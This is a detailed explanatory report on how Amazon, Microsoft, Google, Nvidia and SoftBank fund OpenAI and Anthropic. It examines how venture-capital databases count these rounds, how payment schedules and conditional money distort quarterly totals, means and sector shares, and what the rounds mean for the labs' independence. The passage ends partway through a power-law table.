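# Cloud and chip company funding of frontier AI labs: its effect on venture-capital statistics and on the labs' independence

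## What are these rounds, and how did frontier labs come to depend on them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Neither has a rich parent company to fund it, as Google's lab does. Since 2023, much of their outside money has come from the companies that sell them computing power. These companies are hyperscalers, which run cloud data centres on the largest scale (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and chip makers, mainly Nvidia. Both are strategic investors, which means they invest partly to help their own business, for example by gaining a customer.

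Venture-capital databases count these deals as venture capital, just as they count a fund's $2 million stake in a new software firm, and they are large enough to change what the totals seem to mean. The deals also raise the question of how freely a lab can act when a shareholder is also its supplier and, often, its competitor.

### How an ordinary venture deal works

A venture fund invests money from outside investors, called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds. They commit a fixed sum for about ten years, and the fund's managers call it in as they find companies to back, typically a few dozen. Each company issues preferred shares in return. If someone buys the company cheaply or it closes down, holders of preferred shares get their money back before the founders and employees, who hold common shares, get anything. The fund earns little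 until an "exit", when another company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. The fund then repays the limited partners, and the managers keep part of the profit, commonly a fifth. Most startups return little or nothing, so a few big successes have to make up for the rest.

The price of a deal comes in two versions. Suppose a founder and a fund agree that a startup is worth $8 million as it stands. That is the pre-money valuation. The fund pays in $2 million for new shares, and the company is now the same business with $2 million more in the bank, so its post-money valuation is $10 million and the fund owns a fifth of it. In general:

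- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Valuations are calculated the same way in large rounds as in small ones. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI's latest large round. Adding the $122 billion of "committed capital" that OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March gives the $852 billion post-money valuation in the same announcement. The new investors were buying about 14% of the company. The $852 billion is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid. It also counts all the promised money as paid, although $35 billion of it was conditional, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, received preferred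 shares that turn into common shares when OpenAI lists, much as a small fund would, so its part of the round looks like venture capital in legal form.

### Why the labs outgrew venture funds

To train a frontier model, a lab runs a single calculation on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, after extensive experiments on the same kind of hardware. The spending continues after training because every answer to a user also takes chip time. Computing was the main expense early on. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies, cites a projection of OpenAI's 2022 costs that put computing and data at $416 million, about three quarters of the total, and staff at $89 million. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. By March 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users.

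Labs rent most of this capacity through compute commitments, contracts to buy a stated amount of cloud service or chips over several years. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google contract runs to July 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036, so together they average more than $27 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, uses the company's stock market filing to put Anthropic's compute commitments to all suppliers at roughly $800 billion.

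Venture funds do not hold money on that scale. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026), which summarises a report by the data company PitchBook and the US venture industry's trade association, puts the amount US venture funds had raised from their limited partners by the middle of 2026 at about $62.4 billion. That is roughly half of OpenAI's round, and it has to fund thousands of startups. Andreessen Horowitz, among the largest venture firms, announced $15 billion of new funds in the same period. Investing all of it in OpenAI would have covered an eighth of the round. Hedge funds, mutual fund managers and sovereign wealth funds have invested larger amounts than venture firms, but until 2026 they did not put sums like these into AI labs.

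Companies that sell computing power have the cash for these investments. Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, and The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* reports that it spent $44.2 billion in one quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its plan for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as S&P Global (2026) noted in July. Even a $50 billion investment is manageable with budgets this large, particularly in instalments.

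The cloud companies also have a motive to invest, because a data centre earns nothing until somebody rents it, and a lab with a long contract is about the best customer available. In the release announcing that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, Amazon said that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract. OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's in-house AI chip. Trainium competes with Nvidia's chips, so having a well-known customer helps Amazon market it. Amazon told its shareholders that "the two leading AI labs in the world" had made commitments to it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has also risen in value, producing $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit (Fortune, 2026). It seems unlikely that anyone at Amazon expected gains that large in 2023, so the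 wish for a large customer probably explains the early deals better.

### The main rounds, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment without stating the sum; press reports put it at about $10 billion. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, raised money from Amazon and Google. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon's first $8 billion was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares.

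The 2026 figures come mostly from the labs themselves, in OpenAI's March announcement and Anthropic's announcements of its February round (Anthropic, 2026) and its May round (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Lab | Amount | Post-money valuation | Main backers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1bn | Not disclosed | Microsoft | Company announcement |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | About $10bn | About $29bn | Microsoft | Press reports |
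| 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic | $8bn | None fixed for the notes | Amazon | EconoTimes |
| 2023 to 2025 | Anthropic | About $3bn | Not disclosed | Google | Press reports |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $15bn | About $350bn | Nvidia (up to $10bn), Microsoft (up to $5bn) | Company announcements, press reports |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | GIC and Coatue (leaders); part of the Microsoft and Nvidia pledges | Anthropic |
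| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon ($50bn), Nvidia ($30bn), SoftBank ($30bn) | OpenAI, Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia (leaders); $15bn from hyperscalers | Anthropic |

Between Microsoft's January 2023 investment and the $122 billion round, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 and announced another $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Its valuation rose more than fivefold in the roughly eighteen months between the October 2024 round and the $122 billion round. The table omits Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as new data centres opened. Nvidia's finance chief said in December that the two companies had still not completed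 a definitive agreement, and Epoch AI marks the plan as probably cancelled or on hold.

The strategic investors' share varies a good deal from round to round. Amazon and Nvidia account for $80 billion, or 66%, of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Microsoft also invested, but OpenAI did not disclose how much. SoftBank, which also works with OpenAI on data centres, accounts for $30 billion. The remaining $12 billion comes from Microsoft, about two dozen named financial firms and individuals who put in over $3 billion through their banks.

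By contrast, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February. The round included only "a portion" of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged in November. Those pledges totaled at most $15 billion, so the two companies must have supplied less than half of the round, and possibly much less. Amazon bought $5 billion of the same series of stock, but this was probably on top of the $30 billion, because Amazon bought it in the second quarter and Anthropic had not named it among the February investors.

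Venture and growth funds also led Anthropic's May round. Hyperscalers supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion, or 23%, including $5 billion from Amazon. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, but Anthropic did not disclose the amounts, so the strategic share was somewhat above 23%. Anthropic described the hyperscalers' $15 billion as "previously committed". In April, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon had promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones. Google had promised up to $40 billion the same month. Adding these promises to the May round would therefore count some of the same money twice. Cloud and chip companies supplied most of the money in OpenAI's very large round, but not in Anthropic's two 2026 rounds.

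Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering priced at $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and left Amazon with 14.6% of the company and Google with 13.4%. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, and at the offer price their stakes were worth $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also kept convertible notes that could raise its holding to 23.6%. Suppliers were still investing at the listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia.

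OpenAI remains private. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The latest report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 1 December 2026), narrows this to the first half of the year. OpenAI is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. The listing date matters to OpenAI's finances because the conditional $35 billion from Amazon was to follow either a listing or a technological milestone.

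### Three parts of independence

A lab is independent, as the term is used here, if it can make decisions its investors oppose without losing control, money or computing power it cannot replace. Suppose a lab wants to delay a new model's release by six months for safety testing, but a cloud company that owns a tenth of the lab had planned to resell the model. The cloud company might try to prevent the delay through votes, contractual rights or the lab's reliance on it as a supplier.

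Votes decide who sits on the board, and the board can replace the chief executive, but Anthropic's suppliers have little voting power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of stock that carries no vote except where the law requires one.

Contractual rights are rights an investor has negotiated in writing, such as a veto over a sale of the company, access to information, or a condition on the next instalment of money. An investor doesn't need voting power to hold them. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to contracts that accompanied the IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A lab that delayed a profitable model could miss such a target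 even if nobody had voted against the delay.

Reliance on a supplier is harder to establish from documents. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand, so it was hardly short of cash. But a lab cannot buy several gigawatts of chips and data centres from another supplier at short notice. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might prioritise their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". It also sells through the providers' marketplaces, and Lichtenberg reports that their share of its sales rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% in the nine months to September 2026.

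Both labs have spread this risk across several suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI, which once had only Microsoft as a cloud provider, now names five. The cloud companies also depend on the labs. One that cut off a lab would lose a contract worth $100 billion or more and reduce the value of its own shares in the lab. A supplier might therefore be unwilling to threaten a cutoff but still be able to favour another customer when new chips are scarce.

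## What do venture databases count, and when?

Most people see the labs' funding rounds as part of a quarterly venture-capital total in the news. No public register lists every private round with its size and payment dates, so data companies compile their own lists from press releases, regulatory filings, news reports and information from investors. Each company sets its own rules for what to count and in which quarter. These rules hardly matter for a startup that raises $5 million in a single payment, but they matter a great deal for OpenAI's $122 billion round, because the largest investors agreed to pay in parts and Amazon agreed to pay most of its share only if a condition was met.

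### The written rules

Two reports on the first quarter of 2026 show how much the counting rules differ. PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body, jointly publish the *Venture Monitor* (2026). CB Insights, a competing data company, publishes *State of Venture* (2026), which covers the whole world. Both reports include a page of methodology.

| Matter | PitchBook-NVCA | CB Insights |
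| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct investment by a corporation | Counts it, under "CVC" (corporate venture capital) | Counts purchases of shares; excludes research and business-development contracts |
| Debt | Includes deals that mix debt and equity; keeps pure debt in a separate dataset | Excludes it, even when it is part of a mixed deal |
| Convertible notes | No stated rule | Counts them |
| Instalments | No stated rule | Counts only the instalment invested in the quarter |
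| Conditional money | No stated rule | Excludes it |
| Geography | Companies with headquarters in the US | World, with a separate US figure |
| Later revision | No stated rule; charts show an estimated deal count beside the recorded one | No stated rule |

CB Insights explains its rules with small examples. If a startup is promised $20 million that depends on milestones and first receives $8 million, CB Insights records $8 million. If a startup has closed $5 million of a planned $15 million round, the entry is $5 million. If $1 million of a $3 million deal is a loan, the entry is $2 million.

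PitchBook-NVCA's methodology has nothing comparable for startups' rounds. For venture funds, however, it counts all of a fund's committed capital in the year of the fund's final close, even though the managers will call the money in over several years. Counting a startup's whole round when the investors sign would match that practice, but no written rule requires it.

Crunchbase, a third provider that journalists often cite, counts a corporate round only if the startup has already raised a seed or venture round, according to the glossary published with its quarterly global totals. OpenAI and Anthropic both meet this condition. Crunchbase also warns that its totals for recent quarters rise as late reports come in, especially for seed rounds.

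The databases treat corporations less uniformly than the table suggests. Amazon bought its OpenAI shares through a holding subsidiary, not a venture arm. PitchBook-NVCA's "CVC" category includes such purchases as well as those by real venture arms. CB Insights separates corporations, which took part in 10% of the quarter's deals, from their venture arms, which took part in 7%. The two providers' "CVC" figures therefore cover different groups of investors.

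CB Insights gives the example of a $300 million research partnership with a large corporation, which it excludes even if the partner can later turn the arrangement into shares. When a cloud company buys a lab's shares and signs a cloud contract with it on the same day, as Amazon did with OpenAI in February, only the share purchase counts. Guarantees are also excluded because they involve no sale of shares. In August, NVIDIA agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that an affiliate of OpenAI will rent in Ohio (NVIDIA, 2026). The maximum guarantee is nearly as large as the whole March round, but it adds nothing to either provider's total.

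CB Insights counts convertible notes, so the first $8 billion that Amazon invested in Anthropic qualified even though it was legally a loan. Amazon (2026) reported in its April quarterly filing that it exchanged some of the notes for nonvoting preferred shares in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Those exchanges brought Anthropic no new cash, so a database that recorded them as new rounds would count the same money twice.

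The further $20 billion that Amazon promised Anthropic in April 2026 is harder to classify. None of it was available at first, but portions become available as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw on them. In return for the cash, Anthropic would issue new convertible notes before a stock market listing or common stock after one. Under CB Insights' rules, the promise itself does not count, but a draw before the listing would count in full. A draw today would not count, because Anthropic listed in November and CB Insights excludes money raised by public companies.

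### Two totals for the same quarter

For the first quarter of 2026, PitchBook-NVCA puts US venture funding at $267.2 billion and CB Insights puts it at $236.1 billion. The $31.1 billion difference is slightly more than Anthropic's February round. CB Insights' global total is $285.5 billion, including $49.4 billion for startups outside the US, of which $22.0 billion went to Europe and $21.9 billion to Asia. Subtracting PitchBook-NVCA's US total from that global total would understate the non-US figure as $18.3 billion.

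Most of that gap comes from the five largest deals in the PitchBook-NVCA data, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the driverless-car company Waymo and the data-software company Databricks, which total $195.6 billion. CB Insights counts $175.5 billion for the first four. It does not list Databricks among the quarter's ten largest deals, the smallest of which was $1.4 billion, so it recorded at most that much for Databricks. The five companies therefore account for between $18.7 billion and $20.1 billion of the $31.1 billion gap.

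Databricks announced its round in December 2025 and completed it in February. CB Insights may have counted the round in the earlier quarter, which would be a difference in timing rather than definition.

The remaining $11 billion or $12 billion is spread over the rest of the market. PitchBook-NVCA counts 4,594 US deals and CB Insights 2,810, so the additional ordinary deals probably explain much of it. PitchBook-NVCA also includes debt in mixed deals, which would add to the difference, though the published totals don't show by how much.

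### Why xAI's round has two sizes

The largest disagreement is over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI announced in January that it had raised $20 billion, but CB Insights lists the deal as a $7.5 billion Series E, dated 5 January, at a valuation of $230 billion. PitchBook-NVCA counted four deals above $15 billion in the quarter, and xAI's must have been one of them. The $20 billion figure also fits PitchBook-NVCA's total for the five largest deals. Subtracting OpenAI's $122 billion, Anthropic's $30 billion and Waymo's $16 billion from that total leaves $27.6 billion for xAI and Databricks, and Databricks had announced a little over $7 billion.

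Debt is the likely reason. In October 2025, press reports described a planned $20 billion package for xAI, with about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. A separate company would take on the debt to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. CB Insights doesn't explain its entry, and the final terms may have differed from the October plan. But its figure matches the reported equity exactly, and its rules require it to remove the debt.

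If that explanation is correct, the two figures differ by $12.5 billion because each provider followed its own rules. The $20 billion figure is a better guide to how much computing xAI could pay for, while the $7.5 billion figure better reflects how much investors paid for a share of the company and is closer to what most people mean by venture capital. PitchBook-NVCA also includes mixed deals in both its main dataset and its venture-debt dataset, so adding the two together would count xAI's borrowing twice.

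### How OpenAI's round entered the lists

PitchBook-NVCA and CB Insights both recorded OpenAI's round at the full $122 billion. PitchBook-NVCA included it among the deals investors "completed" in the quarter. The round made up 43% of CB Insights' global total.

CB Insights labels the round "Corporate Minority", as it does the $200 million stake that Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, bought in the crypto exchange OKX. The label evidently marks an operating company's purchase of a minority stake. Anthropic's February round has an ordinary venture label, Series G. A subscriber could use the labels to separate the two kinds of deal, but CB Insights includes both in the same headline number, which it calls "equity funding" in its charts and "venture funding" in its summary.

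CB Insights dates the round 27 February and gives a valuation of $840 billion, while OpenAI announced $852 billion on 31 March. On 27 February the only investors were Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Their $110 billion, added to the pre-money valuation of $730 billion, gives $840 billion. The other $12 billion came later. CB Insights seems to have updated the amount raised but not the date or the valuation.

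The date also suggests that the entry measures signed commitments rather than payments. Amazon and SoftBank signed their agreements on 27 February, but neither had yet paid for its shares.

### When the money was due

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing that US companies use to disclose important events, describes two commitments to buy OpenAI's Series C preferred stock. Amazon had to buy $15 billion on 31 March, subject to certain closing conditions, and would buy another $35 billion under a second contract. It described the second purchase as "separate from and in addition to" its $15 billion investment in OpenAI's "current funding round". By that description, the round was $87 billion and the other $35 billion was a separate agreement.

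The second contract works as follows:

- Amazon may buy some or all of the $35 billion of shares whenever it likes.
- It must buy whatever is left once OpenAI either meets specified milestones or lists its shares in the US, subject to further conditions.
- If Amazon has not invested the money by 31 December 2028, the obligations on both sides end. That date can move forward in some circumstances.
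- If certain conditions are met only after a listing, Amazon will receive listed common stock at the same effective price per share.

These terms favour Amazon if OpenAI becomes more valuable, because Amazon can buy early at the February price. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is now seeking, the shares Amazon can buy for $35 billion would be worth roughly $50 billion. OpenAI cannot call for the money until it reaches a milestone or lists its shares. Amazon did not describe the milestones in the filing and withheld confidential parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI is to reaching one.

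Amazon confirmed in its first-quarter report that it had paid the $15 billion by 31 March. Its balance sheet supports this, as its stakes in private companies, excluding Anthropic, rose from about $1.4 billion at the end of December to about $16.1 billion at the end of March. The $35 billion was still a commitment in the same report. OpenAI has not gone public since then, so one of the two events that would oblige Amazon to pay has not happened.

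SoftBank Group planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in three payments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, Japan time. The payments did not depend on milestones, but the later ones would be made earlier if OpenAI listed sooner. SoftBank made all three on schedule. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms the April payment, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms the July payment. Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports the October payment from SoftBank's November results. By then, SoftBank had invested a total of $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company.

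SoftBank borrowed the money for at least the first two payments, $10 billion each, under a short-term loan agreement signed in March. The databases still record this $20 billion as equity. CB Insights' rule against debt covers only money that a startup borrows, and OpenAI issued shares and owes SoftBank's lenders nothing.

Whether SoftBank's first $10 billion payment belongs to the first quarter depends on when it was sent and which time zone is used. In spring, Tokyo is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so a payment sent from Tokyo before 4 p.m. on 1 April was sent on 31 March in San Francisco. It seems fair to give the databases the benefit of the doubt and accept the payment as a first-quarter one.

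Nvidia's payments are the hardest to trace because it reports its investments in private companies as a single sum. Press reports described its $30 billion as three instalments, like SoftBank's. Nvidia's report for the quarter to 26 April put its private-company investments at $18.6 billion, including some money for infrastructure funds (NVIDIA, 2026). Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI, which is very unlikely, $11.4 billion of the promised $30 billion would still have been unpaid.

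The same report also gives a rough lower limit on what Nvidia had paid OpenAI. Nvidia's outstanding investment commitments to all companies came to $27 billion. If these included the unpaid part of the OpenAI promise, as they should have, Nvidia had paid OpenAI at least $3 billion by late April. A first instalment of $10 billion is well within the two limits, although the filing doesn't prove that Nvidia paid one.

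Nvidia's next quarterly report shows a further $13.1 billion of net purchases of private companies' shares in the quarter to 26 July, which is consistent with a second instalment to OpenAI. Nvidia still had $25 billion of equity investments to make, "subject to certain contingencies", and expected to make $18 billion of them by the end of January 2027. These could include a last $10 billion to OpenAI. News coverage has tended to overlook the payment schedule. For example, The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) counts the full $30 billion as already invested.

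| Investor | Promised | Paid by 31 March 2026 | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, first contract | $15bn | $15bn | Complete |
| Amazon, second contract | $35bn | None | Awaiting a milestone or listing when Amazon reported in April; OpenAI still private in December |
| SoftBank | $30bn | $10bn, if the April payment counts | Complete on 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30bn | At most $18.6bn; $10bn if it paid the first of three equal instalments | Individual payments not disclosed |
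| All others | $12bn | At most $12bn | Schedule not disclosed |
| Total | $122bn | At most $55.6bn | At least $57bn paid by October if the other investors paid in full, plus whatever Nvidia had paid |

At least $55 billion of the round, or 45%, was therefore unpaid when the quarter ended. This minimum consists of Amazon's conditional $35 billion and SoftBank's last two payments, and assumes that Nvidia and all the smaller investors had paid in full. Nvidia's filing shows that it had not, and adding its unpaid $11.4 billion raises the minimum to $66.4 billion, or 54%. If Nvidia had paid only the first of three equal instalments, the unpaid amount was $75 billion, or 61%. This is the most plausible of the three figures, but it relies on press reports about Nvidia's payment schedule, while the 54% is based on the companies' own documents.

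### Did CB Insights break its own rule?

CB Insights broke two of its own rules by entering $122 billion. It excludes conditional money, and Amazon's $35 billion was conditional. It also counts an instalment only in the quarter when the investor pays it, and SoftBank's second and third instalments fell in later quarters. Under both rules, the entry would have been at most $55.6 billion, and more probably about $47 billion. PitchBook-NVCA also entered $122 billion, but it broke no rule because its methodology has no rules on conditional money or instalments.

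CB Insights gives no reason beside the entry. The most likely one is that OpenAI announced on 31 March that the round had closed, and CB Insights accepts a press release as verification. That works well enough for an ordinary venture round, because investors usually pay when the round closes. When this round closed, the investors had signed, but much of the money had still to be paid.

There are also practical reasons to enter the whole round at once. Nvidia did not publish its payment dates, so no outside analyst could have entered its instalments in the correct quarters. A single entry also keeps pieces of one deal from appearing in the statistics for years. But neither reason applies to Amazon or SoftBank, which both published their terms on 27 February, more than a month before the quarter ended. CB Insights lists regulatory filings among its accepted sources, so it could have removed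 $55 billion without guessing.

The error is large for the first quarter but smaller for 2026 as a whole, since SoftBank made all its payments within the year and they belong in the annual total, provided that CB Insights doesn't count them again. CB Insights also included Amazon's $35 billion in its total for early 2026, but under its own rules, which exclude public companies, that money may not count as venture funding in any quarter. If Amazon doesn't have to pay until OpenAI's planned listing in 2027, OpenAI may already be a public company when it receives the money.

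## How far does one round move the totals, averages and shares?

Without OpenAI's $122 billion round, CB Insights' global total for the first quarter of 2026 falls from $285.5 billion to $163.5 billion. CB Insights did the same subtraction and called the remainder the strongest quarter since the first quarter of 2022.

That is accurate but a little generous, because it removes the largest deal from one quarter but not from the others. The last quarter of 2025 totaled $142.3 billion with every deal included. Removing the Anthropic, Waymo and xAI deals as well lowers the 2026 figure to $110.0 billion, less than the full total of either of the two previous quarters.

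The US figures follow the same pattern. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reports that US funding of $267.2 billion would have been a record even without OpenAI. That seems right, since the remaining $145.2 billion is well above the quarterly average of about $90 billion in 2021, the best earlier year. But PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) removes the five largest deals, which cuts the total by 73.2% to $71.6 billion, below the 2025 quarterly average of about $80 billion.

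A fairer comparison excludes the largest fundraisers from both years. NVCA's *Yearbook* (2026) puts US investment in 2025 at $320 billion, 30% of which went to ten companies. The other companies raised about $224 billion, or $56 billion a quarter. The $71.6 billion for early 2026 is 28% higher, even though it excludes five deals from a single quarter and the 2025 figure excludes only ten companies from the whole year. The rest of the US market therefore grew, but by much less than the headline totals, which more than tripled.

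### The mean and the median

CB Insights reported a mean deal size of $66.3 million for the quarter and a median of $4.0 million. The median is the size of the middle deal when all deals are ranked from smallest to largest.

The mean can only include deals whose size CB Insights knows. Dividing $285.5 billion by $66.3 million gives about 4,300 such deals, out of 6,599 in the database. Without OpenAI, the calculation is:

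- $163.5 billion ÷ 4,300 deals = about $38 million

One deal had therefore added $28 million to the mean deal size worldwide. Removing the Anthropic, Waymo and xAI deals as well lowers the mean to about $25.6 million, close to the $23.5 million for 2025. The median stays at $4.0 million throughout, because removing one deal from 4,300 moves the midpoint by half a place, and the deals around the midpoint are about the same size.

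Some gap between mean and median deal size is normal, because the statistics combine seed rounds with much larger late-stage rounds. The mean was already about six times the median in 2022, before the labs' giant rounds, and it was nearly seventeen times the median in the first quarter of 2026. The gap is much smaller within a single stage. In the PitchBook-NVCA data, the average Series A round (usually a startup's first large round after its seed money) was $39.6 million and the median was $19.6 million.

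The median also rose, from $3.1 million in 2025 to $4.0 million, and OpenAI's round can't have caused that. The typical deal may have become larger, but a median also rises when small deals drop out of the data. Early-stage deals fell from 72% of CB Insights' deals in 2022 to 64% in early 2026. Late reporting of small rounds probably matters too. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which reports CB Insights' figures for the first nine months of the year, gives a median of $3.4 million and a mean of $49.8 million.

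### Shares of the total

A giant deal adds to the total used to calculate a share and, if it belongs to the group being measured, to that group's amount as well. To remove the deal, one subtracts it from each figure it was added to. The table applies this to US deal value, in billions of dollars.

| Group | Published share | Removed | Calculation | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | 88.8% | Five largest deals | (237.3 − 195.6) ÷ 71.6 | 58% |
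| Bay Area companies | 83% | Five largest deals | (221.1 − 195.6) ÷ 71.6 | 36% |
| New York City companies | 4% | Five largest deals | 11.4 ÷ 71.6 | 16% |
| Companies with at least one female founder | 61.9% | OpenAI and Anthropic | (165.6 − 152.0) ÷ 115.2 | 12% |
| Companies with only female founders | 0.6% | OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.7 ÷ 115.2 | 1.5% |
| Life sciences companies, 2025 | 11.6% | AI mega-rounds | NVCA's own estimate | About 20% |

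The AI calculation works only if PitchBook classes all five companies as AI, which it very probably does. The second-quarter *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026) tags OpenAI, Anthropic, Databricks and Waymo as AI in a list of leading startups, and xAI does little besides AI. AI still made up most of the remaining money and 42.5% of deals by number, so investors did prefer AI, but a reader of the headline figure would think that almost nobody was funding anything else.

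The Bay Area figure assumes that PitchBook places all five companies there. PitchBook's list puts four of them in San Francisco or Mountain View, and xAI had its headquarters in Palo Alto. New York's share nearly quadruples even though the amount its companies raised is unchanged.

The figures on female founders are the most misleading of the set. PitchBook and NVCA count any company with at least one female founder, which includes Anthropic because its president, Daniela Amodei, is one of its seven founders. The share of US deal value going to such companies rose from 35.3% in 2025 to 61.9% in the first quarter of 2026, but their share of deals fell from 21.4% to 19.9%. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, their share of deal value was about 12%.

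The same two deals had the opposite effect on companies founded only by women, lowering their share. It fell from 1.0% in 2025 to 0.6%, but would have risen to 1.5% without the two labs. The 2025 percentages also include giant rounds, so neither comparison with 2025 is exact, and measuring a trend would require removing such rounds from both years.

NVCA's life sciences estimate has a different weakness. Life sciences companies raised $37.3 billion in 2025. For that to be 20% of the total, the total would have to be about $187 billion, so NVCA must have excluded roughly $133 billion of AI mega-rounds, which is plausible. But the calculation excludes AI's largest rounds and keeps those in life sciences, and any sector's share rises if only another sector's largest rounds are removed. NVCA then compares the result with the sector's historical share, which is calculated without any exclusions.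 The dollar amount is better evidence that the sector was holding up, since $37.3 billion is in line with annual totals from 2019 to 2024.

### Does a power law make the giant round normal?

One objection to excluding these rounds is that venture capital has always depended on a few extreme cases, so the exclusion removes what one wants to measure. Investors call this dependence the power law, and the PitchBook analyst Stanford (2025) describes it as fundamental to the business in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*. About 80% of investments return no more than the money put in, and fewer than 5% return twenty times that amount or more.

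Those numbers are about returns, whereas the disputed statistics are about round sizes. A return depends on how a company turns out, but investors and founders negotiate the size of a round before they know that. Round sizes may follow a power law too, but evidence about returns doesn't establish it.

Suppose they do. In a power law, the fraction of deals larger than some size *x* is

(*m* ÷ *x*)^α

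where *m* is the smallest deal and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.5, doubling the size cuts the number of deals above it by a factor of 2.8. If α is 1.1, it cuts the number by a factor of only 2.1, so very large deals are more common. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite.

The exponent makes an enormous difference to how much of the money the largest deal should take. For *n* deals, the expected size of the largest divided by the expected total is approximately

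((α − 1) ÷ α) × Γ(1 − 1/α) × *n*^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 4,300 deals, this comes to about 5% at an exponent of 1.5 and about 45% at 1.1. OpenAI took 43%, so an exponent of 1.1 seems to fit almost perfectly.

The fit is worse than it seems. With an exponent of 1.1, a few rare quarters with very large deals pull the expected values far above what usually happens. The largest deal would take about 10% of the total in a typical quarter, and 43% or more in only about one quarter in fifteen. With an exponent of 1.5, the typical share is about 3%, and a deal like OpenAI's would occur about once in fifty years. The first quarter of 2026 is therefore unusual even under 1.1, the more extreme exponent, though not astonishing.

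CB Insights' mega-round figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent. If rounds above $100 million follow a power law, their average size should be $100 million × α ÷ (α − 1), and one can solve for α:

| Quarter | Mega-rounds | Total | Average | Implied exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2022 | 432 | $102.7bn | $238m | 1.7 |
| Q4 2023 | 110 | $29.7bn | $270m | 1.6 |
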